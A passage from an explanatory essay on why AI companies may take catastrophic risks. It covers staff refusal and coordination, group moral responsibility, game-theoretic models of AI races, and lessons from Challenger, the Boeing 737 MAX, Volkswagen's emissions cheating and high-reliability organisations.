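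Kovarik himself advised people not to comply with things they oppose. Finding a replacement takes time, and the replacement is probably less skilled, or the company would have hired them already. So refusing to build a dangerous capability slows the work a little, even if it does not stop it. For safety researchers, such as those who test for dangerous capabilities, the same fact is a reason to stay, because their replacements would do slower and worse work.

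Workers can also coordinate their refusals. Each of the ten engineers could promise to refuse on the condition that at least five others promise the same, so that nobody has to go first. Ellen argued more broadly that treating the choice as an individual one was limiting. She said that if career advisers stopped recommending jobs at AI companies, a whole community might come to see the work as something to restrict. A staff member of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, disagreed. He thought that working at these companies, even in roles outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Coordination is much harder between companies than within a team, since the people who would need to join in may work for a rival in another country.

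A third reply is that a refusal can be worthwhile even if it will probably make no difference. A person is pivotal if their choice alone changes the outcome, and a small chance of being pivotal can matter a great deal when the stakes are large. Suppose a launch has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, and an engineer's refusal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping it. Her refusal saves one life on average, which most people would think worth losing a job over. Her chance of stopping the launch may well be higher. If leaders would back down after some number of refusals between 1 and 500, but nobody knows which number, each refusal has about a 1 in 500 chance of being the one that changes their minds.

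This arithmetic can justify staying as easily as leaving. An engineer who believes that staying gives her a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the same disaster can do this calculation too and keep her job. Neither person can check the number, and the one who stays keeps her salary, which gives her a reason to believe an estimate that favors staying.

### Who is responsible

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or by blaming everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means. He preferred to judge each person separately, by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily.

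A group member can help cause an outcome even if changing their vote alone would not have prevented it. Suppose a committee of seven votes six to one to launch a model that then does great harm. No single vote changed the result, so if responsibility required a deciding vote, none of the six would be responsible. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, suggested a weaker test, under which a person contributes if their act was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce the outcome. Four votes were enough to launch, and each of the six votes belongs to a set of four that would have fallen short without it, so all six members contributed.

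The three reviewers at the start of this section are a harder case, because none of them supported the launch. List used a similar example, in which a court finds a defendant liable although each of its three judges would have found him not liable. If only those who support a decision are responsible for it, nobody is responsible for that verdict. Building on his work with Pettit, he argued that the group itself can be responsible. A group is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements about its choices and act on those judgements, has access to the information it needs, and is free to choose otherwise. An AI company with a safety framework, a testing programme and a board that can cancel a launch seems to meet all three conditions.

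His main example of what happens otherwise was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the deaths. List admitted that such a gap does not prove the company was responsible, since people are sometimes hurt when nobody is to blame, as in a freak stampede. But he suggested that governments could prevent some gaps by licensing powerful organisations only if they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible.

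Others reject the idea of corporate guilt. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, accepted for the sake of argument that some groups are moral agents but denied that large corporations are. He concluded that states should not prosecute them. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that blaming corporations achieves nothing useful that we couldn't achieve without it, and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. One reason for unease is that a large fine on an AI company would reduce the value of everyone's shares, including those of employees who had argued against the launch.

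Even if a company is responsible, its staff may be too. List thought that individuals can be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, for authorising them, or for designing the organisation that made them. But he denied that these individual shares must add up to all of the group's responsibility.

The fact that nobody intended the harm is a good defence against the charge of wanting it. It may also clear a member of the monitoring team who checked her own system carefully and could not have known that the other two findings were weak. We don't normally blame people for outcomes they could not reasonably have foreseen, and a company of thousands contains many people in that position.

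But people can be to blame without intending harm, like a driver who hits someone while looking at his phone. Leaders who know that their reviewers never discuss the launch as a whole, and who could easily ask them to, are at least careless if they don't. If they don't ask because they expect an unwelcome answer, they have knowingly accepted the risk. A structural explanation of a harmful launch may therefore add to the blame on whoever built or kept the structure.

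The excuse also weakens with experience. Each of the three reviewers might reasonably have assumed that the others were satisfied. Once they learn that they all opposed the launch, they know that the procedure can lead to a decision they all oppose, and they share some responsibility if they use it again without objecting.

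## Mathematical models of competition between AI developers

A company that expected a less careful rival to overtake it could take a risk that all its staff dislike, even if it pooled their judgements perfectly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this situation. Later models change some of its assumptions, which changes some of its conclusions.

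### A race between two teams

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution makes a team less likely to finish first. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the first AI counts.

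The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking fewer precautions. If μ is 10, a team that abandons all its precautions gains one point, while capability can be worth up to ten. If μ is 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on which team takes fewer precautions.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much worse it considers a rival's success than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

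The teams are in equilibrium when none of them can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows anything about its own or its rival's capability, and both choose the same s. Each then wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ.
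- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, so the team loses ε/2.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/2 and s = μ/(2e). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(2e). If μ is at least 2e, both teams take complete precautions.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team has a 25 per cent chance of winning safely. If both took complete precautions (s = 1), each would have a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, with no risk of disaster. But a team that dropped to 0.9 while its rival stayed at 1 would win about 60 per cent of the time, and its chance of winning safely would rise to about 54 per cent. The rival would then have a reason to cut its own precautions, and the cuts would continue until both teams reached 0.5. They would stop there because a team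 that dropped to 0.4 while its rival stayed at 0.5 would reduce its chance of winning safely to about 24 per cent.

### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

With n teams, each has a one in n chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting its precautions. If nobody knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). When μ and e both equal 1, that chance is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three and 80 per cent for five.

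Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

A modelled team that knows only its own capability takes precautions in proportion to it. Weak teams take more risks because they have little chance of winning if they are careful. People may behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead.

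When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ, it sets its safety at Δ/e, because if it took more precautions, the second team could profitably cut its own and overtake it. Two teams that are almost equally capable therefore take almost no precautions.

More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if capability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. In this case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

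### Enmity without malice

A team can have high "enmity" in the model's sense while wishing everyone well. Suppose a team doesn't care who gets the money or the credit, but thinks that a rival with a working AI would have a 60 per cent chance of misusing it or later losing control of it. A rival's success is then worth only 0.4 to this team, so its enmity is 0.6. If two teams think this of each other, neither knows anyone's capability, and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 17 per cent. If each team sincerely comes to put the other's chance of a bad outcome at 90 per cent, that distrust leads both to take more risks, and the chance of disaster rises to 44 per cent.

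Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote in TIME that some people fear a more reckless lab will decide everyone's future if a safer one pauses. Employees who stay at an AI company because they expect a less responsible one to gain power have high enmity in this sense, even if they have close friends at the other company.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. In the two-team example, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the danger if neither team knows its own or the other's capability. However, Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust case may deter companies from working together on safety, even when the public would clearly benefit.

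### When rules help and when they do harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a government should regulate an AI race. In the model, developers are either safe or unsafe, and they tend to copy whichever approach earns more. Unsafe developers work faster, for example 1.5 times as fast, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers who finish together share the prize.

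In a race for a huge prize that is not far off, developers who are all unsafe reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as if they were all safe, but they lose it with probability p. They would all do better by being safe if 1.5(1 − p) is less than 1, or p is above about 33 per cent.

Developers won't necessarily be safe. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, an unsafe developer does better on average when 1.5(1 − p) × 1.5 is greater than 0.5, or p is below 78 per cent.

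Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would all prefer a safe race but end up in an unsafe one, and rules can help them. Above 78 per cent, they are careful without rules. Below 33 per cent, rules hold back progress that would have left developers better off. Han and colleagues found that when the prize is a long way off, a government should under some conditions even encourage risk-taking.

However, they measured welfare by the developers' average payoff. The results held when a setback also hurt the other developers in the race, but a catastrophe could hurt billions of people outside it. If we counted those people, rules could be worth having at risks far below 33 per cent.

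### Whether it pays to race at all

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubted this and illustrated why with a simple game. Two players have ten units of wealth each, and building AI costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if either player builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything. The table shows one player's average gain or loss.

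| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Don't build | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best choice here is to do whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they don't trust the others to help. Both players do best if neither builds, so neither is tempted to build as long as each is confident that the other won't.

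The answer depends on q, the chance of disaster. Building alone is worth 9 − 20q, which is better than doing nothing if q is below 45 per cent, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival is building, joining in is worth −1 − 10q and staying out is worth −10, so when q is above 90 per cent a player should refuse to build even if the rival goes ahead.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, worked out a general version of the lower threshold. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt whenever the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, although fear of losing is the usual argument for racing. The post noted that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of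 disaster at 10 per cent or more. But a commenter pointed out that a leader might expect AI to let them live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader could value winning so much that the threshold would be far higher.

The fact that AI companies are hurrying doesn't prove that hurrying is in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities that rush to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city learns nothing about what the horses contain by watching its neighbours rush.

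Grace also constructed a case in which a developer should put all its effort into safety even though its rival puts everything into speed. In this case, unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The careful developer gives up a 50 per cent chance of winning, but half the value of its safety work carries over to the rival, and making the rival's AI safer is worth more than the chance of winning with unsafe AI. This cannot happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team's precautions protect only its own AI.

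### When a rival will build anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that making the catastrophe worse does not deter anyone from racing. Grace's table shows why this might be true. If the rival is certain to build, a player faces a 50 per cent chance of disaster whether it builds or not. Building is better by 4 units, and would still be better by 4 if the disaster meant losing 1,000 units instead of 10, because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way.

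The loss from a disaster does not cancel out if the rival might hold back, because a player can then avoid the disaster by not building, or if a second builder makes disaster more likely. If a second builder raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 70 per cent, building is still the better choice when the loss is 10 units, but much the worse one when it is 1,000. Tan noted that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) had found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. They studied players who were still deciding whether to race, while Tan studied players who were already racing.

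As remedies, Tan proposed making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. Liability would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, which no company could pay. Tan argued that the threat of liability could still deter a company beforehand, but Shavell's work on people who cannot pay for the harm they cause gives reason to doubt this. Sharing the prize avoids this problem because a winner that survives has something to share.

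Firms may even race to build something they expect to do them more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If there are more than a critical number of firms, they all race even though the average value of success to them is negative. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

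This could explain why some leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that slowed everyone would remove the pressure on each firm to keep up. Leaders could do both sincerely, although hypocrites might do the same.

### When rivals can respond to one another

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions only once, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. A firm's profits grow as its own AI improves and shrink as its rival's AI improves. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

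If the risk is low, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace permanently. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may either race or keep to the safe pace. In one such example, two firms that are level each get 0.40 from keeping to the safe pace forever and 0.345 from racing forever, so both prefer the safe pace. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down alone until its rival catches up and then races. If it expects its rival to race regardless, it will race too.

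Fudenberg and Koh also studied firms that keep new capabilities secret until they deploy them. The longer the delay, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain pacing in the middle range. This is nearly the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where ignorance was safest. The results differ because teams that choose only once can use information only to decide how much risk to take, while firms that can respond to each other can also use it to check that a rival is keeping its side of a bargain. Among the other models Fudenberg and Koh list that treat information differently, Stafford and colleagues (2022) studied a race in which developers can learn by waiting, and Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

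Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely: companies trust one another, they gain a lot if they all cooperate, they lose a lot if none do, a company that cooperates alone loses little, and a company that cheats gains little. Secrecy makes the last condition harder to meet, because a company that cheats can profit for longer before anyone notices.

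Countries may have similar reasons to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a challenger, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### How much difference competition could make

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three to maximise their joint profits, they take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Those profits exclude losses to anyone outside the labs, so the lower risk comes entirely from the labs' own interest in surviving.

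Gan separated two reasons for racing. Each lab wants to win customers from the others by arriving early, and each counts only a third of the danger it creates because the other two bear the rest. If arriving early won no extra customers, the labs would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent. If the labs still competed for customers but each counted all the danger it created, the chance would fall only to 33 per cent. The two reasons reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to measure how much each contributes.

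Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the value of arriving early so that the labs in the model would race at the assumed speed. The figures therefore don't show that competition makes real companies hurry, but they do illustrate how competition can undo other safety measures. If every lab had to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, partly because the labs would race faster.

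The models give different results for what happens when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals should slow down too if the company's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals may respond to a small slowdown by slowing down or speeding up, depending on the size of the prize, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs. The results are more consistent on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed, and in Gan's calculations the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 81 per cent with four.

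### Customers, courts and latecomers

Drug companies also want to reach the market first, yet they do not usually abandon safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers penalize carelessness. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on other people, and regulators may struggle to understand the technology or keep up with it.

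When customers notice failures, competition can make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers firms, such as travel agencies, that build chatbots on another company's model. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation. Competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. But the company that supplies the model may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, so its results apply to bad advice and offensive answers, not to the disasters in the race models.

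Being first is often not an advantage, although the models also assume that it is. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the law is clearer. Askell and colleagues accepted that AI might have no first-mover advantage, in which case companies would have much less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies may deploy too early when being first is valuable, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. Competition may also continue indefinitely, unlike the race in *Racing to the Precipice*, which one team wins for good. Companies would still have a reason to hurry, but those that fell behind could recover.

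### The company as a single player

Nearly all these models treat a company as a single decision-maker. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know exactly what risk they are taking and choose it. If real companies behaved this way, the structural explanation would apply to the industry, but each company's leaders would be knowingly accepting the danger. The models therefore do not explain how a company gets its staff to go along with that choice.

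The models show why it matters whose preferences the company follows. In the two-team race with μ = 1, where nobody knows any team's capability, there is no risk of disaster if employees with an enmity of 0.5 set the level of safety at both companies. If leaders with an enmity of 0.9 set it instead, the risk is 44 per cent. Pay can also raise enmity without changing anyone's opinion of the rival. An engineer who thinks another company would handle AI just as well as her own still loses money on her shares if that company wins.

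A company does not necessarily choose its level of safety, since separate teams can approve a launch whose overall risk nobody has estimated. A treaty or common rule that removed every reason to race would not prevent an accident that happened this way, though it might give the company more time to notice the problem.

Askell and colleagues analysed companies as if they cared only about profit, but thought this was unrealistic because many of the people who run them care about the effects of their work. They also warned that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, a leader who has learned from such models to expect rivals to race will race too, even if every rival would prefer to stop.

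## What accidents in other industries show

In the race models, each company knows how much risk it is taking. Accident investigators can check whether real organisations do. One of the best-documented cases is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

### How NASA came to accept the risk

The contractor Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. On *Challenger*'s last flight, a joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the booster's wall. For years before that, NASA had been finding damaged O-rings after flights.

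When Vaughan first read the official findings on the Challenger accident, she expected to write about managers who had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, explained how NASA's records changed her mind. In 1985, for instance, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after severe O-ring damage, and the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it before every later flight. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and justified an exception. Mulloy had followed the rules, but members of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought he had ignored a ban on launching.

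Vaughan found that when engineers and managers saw damage after a flight, they repeatedly treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and flew again. When the shuttle came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Some repairs seemed to work because several flights without damage followed. Once damage became frequent, it looked routine. O-rings were never supposed to erode at all, but over nearly a decade NASA accepted more and more erosion. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

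The shuttle's 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last launch were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 38 per cent of the time. Even with a 1 in 10 chance, it would happen 8 per cent of the time.

NASA was also under production pressure, in which the push to meet schedules and output targets makes safety work look like delay. The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget, and NASA's leaders tried to protect their funding by launching more often. A booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost money, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

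The engineers accepted the O-ring erosion too. Those who later opposed the launch had prepared the charts that called the erosion an acceptable risk. The Commission found that tests during 1985 had left some Thiokol engineers increasingly worried and frustrated. But Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, testified that test results had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. An anonymous survey a year or two earlier might well have found little concern about the O-rings. Low concern among an AI company's staff could therefore be a product of the company's history rather than a separate explanation of what the company does.

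### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. Boisjoly compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. That evening they told NASA managers by teleconference not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

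The engineers' evidence was thin. More soot had leaked past the O-rings on the 53°F flight than on any other, but some had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

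Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided to recommend the launch. When the teleconference resumed, a NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

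Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." With so little data, nobody could have proved that the seals would hold or that they would fail, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case. None of the people involved had deliberately shifted the burden of proof, and Lund noticed the change only days later.

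The managers with the final say never heard about the argument. At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought people at his own level had settled the matter. It was 36°F (2°C) at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The Commission concluded that the launch would very probably not have gone ahead if the managers who made the final decision had known all the facts.

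This was an example of structural secrecy, and NASA's formal reviews had the same effect. At the lowest level, engineers argued for whole days over thick packs of charts. By the top review, their case had shrunk to two pages, presented in ten minutes, that left out the contradictory data.

### Mistake or choice?

Aldrich clearly fits the structural explanation, because he didn't know about the warning. Mulloy and Hardy are harder to classify, because they heard it and went ahead. They would fit the amoral calculator explanation if they had believed the warning and accepted the danger to the crew. Vaughan concluded that they believed the launch was safe because years of formal decisions had taught them to think so. Her documents make this plausible, but they can't rule out private doubts.

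Vaughan also found that the Commission had heard a skewed sample of the engineers. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. Boisjoly, however, testified that no engineer in the room at Thiokol had ever spoken in favour of launching.

Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The organisation had shaped him and Thompson too, yet they opposed the launch until there seemed no point in continuing. Its structure made the launch likely but didn't force everyone to support it.

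The strongest evidence for a structural explanation came in 2003, when a second shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up on its return to Earth. A piece of foam had fallen from the fuel tank and damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had again come to see the damage as normal. Vaughan had warned in 1996 that replacing staff would not prevent another accident, because the new people would face the same pressures. By then, few of the senior managers from 1986 were still in their posts. The official report on *Columbia* agreed with her analysis, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, notes that she largely wrote the relevant chapter, so the report wasn't independent confirmation.

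### Boeing's 737 MAX

The *Challenger* disaster is weak evidence about the effects of commercial rivalry. *Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, uses it to show that disasters happen even without competitive pressure, although Vaughan thought that competing for a share of the federal budget had much the same effect on NASA. Boeing clearly did face commercial competition.

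When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing had to choose between designing a new aircraft and modifying its old 737. Modification was quicker and cheaper, and it would spare airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. Boeing fitted larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled, and added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down to compensate.

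At first, MCAS on Boeing's 737 MAX was a minor system that would act only when the nose pitched steeply upwards, which is rare. Boeing's engineers gradually gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. On two flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in March 2019, killed 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

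The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had made this seem reasonable. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers' concerns. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued that the system had already proved itself on a military tanker, although the version on the 737 MAX differed in important ways.

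Barkett and colleagues present all this as normalisation of deviance, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Congressional investigators judged Boeing more harshly. They found that it had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The House committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan. If the report's findings are right, normalisation of deviance can explain how MCAS grew, but neither it nor structural secrecy can explain why pilots didn't know about MCAS, because somebody at Boeing chose to conceal it.

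### Volkswagen's deliberate cheating

Volkswagen is a much clearer case of knowing wrongdoing. In 2015 US regulators accused the company of selling about half a million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The cars used their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and admitted that supervisors had turned to the software after realising they couldn't build an engine that would both meet US limits and sell. Some engineers objected, and a senior supervisor told them to carry on and not get caught.

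Volkswagen's supervisors faced much the same pressure as Boeing's engineers, so finding pressure inside a company doesn't settle which explanation is right. Whether people hid what they were doing is more useful evidence. NASA's managers signed and filed their waivers, while Volkswagen's software served its purpose only if it stayed secret.

This test has limits when applied to AI companies. Hiding a known danger from a regulator would be strong evidence that leaders knowingly chose to take the risk. But being open about the danger doesn't rule out a knowing choice, because leaders can announce that their technology might kill everyone and still decide to build it.

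### Are such accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the instruments gave operators confusing and partly contradictory information. *Organizational Risks* adds that a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown another important valve was closed. These faults were dangerous mainly in combination, and the operators' training had not prepared them for it.

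Perrow thought that managers of such systems face two needs they cannot both meet. Operators need freedom to improvise when the parts interact in unexpected ways, but tight coupling requires strict central control. Adding safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex.

*Challenger* doesn't fit this theory well. Thiokol's engineers predicted which part would fail and why, so NASA could have prevented the accident by listening to them.

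Todd La Porte and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory, known as high-reliability organisations. They included air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover land jets on a short, crowded deck. The crews usually followed a strict hierarchy, but in busy or dangerous moments the people closest to the problem took charge regardless of rank. This allowed them to have both central control and local freedom, at different times.

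Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of such organisations, including a "preoccupation with failure". In one of their examples, a sailor lost a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. He reported it, and the crew sent the airborne planes to land elsewhere while they searched. The next day his commander praised him in front of the crew for reporting the loss. NASA, by contrast, treated small failures as evidence that the shuttle could survive them.

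The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, even though this case should have favored the optimists, since the armed forces took enormous care and no weapon had ever exploded by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal to take off instead, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway. An officer stopped them by driving out and flashing his headlights.

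Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better, and that military units often covered up mistakes instead of learning from them. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed accidents were impossible. The same event can support either theory, because a safety device nearly caused a disaster and an alert officer prevented it.

Even if high reliability is possible, it may not last. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen suggested in 1997 that organisations work within three limits, beyond which they go bankrupt, the work becomes unbearable, or they have an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers save effort to keep the work bearable. Both push the organisation towards the third limit, which they can't see until they cross it. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, called this "drift into failure" and stressed that each small step makes the next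 easier to justify.

AI companies would find it harder to resist this drift than an aircraft carrier's crew would. The crew practises the same operations every day with equipment it knows well, and doesn't have to sell anything. Frontier AI companies replace their models every few months and don't fully understand how those models work.

However, technology companies can be very reliable when they want to be. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. Leaders agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and engineers can delay new features if a service exceeds that limit. Leaders can usually overrule the engineers, but doing so has drawbacks and requires a written review afterwards. The paper attributes this reliability more to the advance commitment than to any natural alignment of interests. Still,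 a company has a reason to make that commitment when its own service fails and it loses customers, and it lacks that reason when strangers bear the harm.

### Two applications to AI companies

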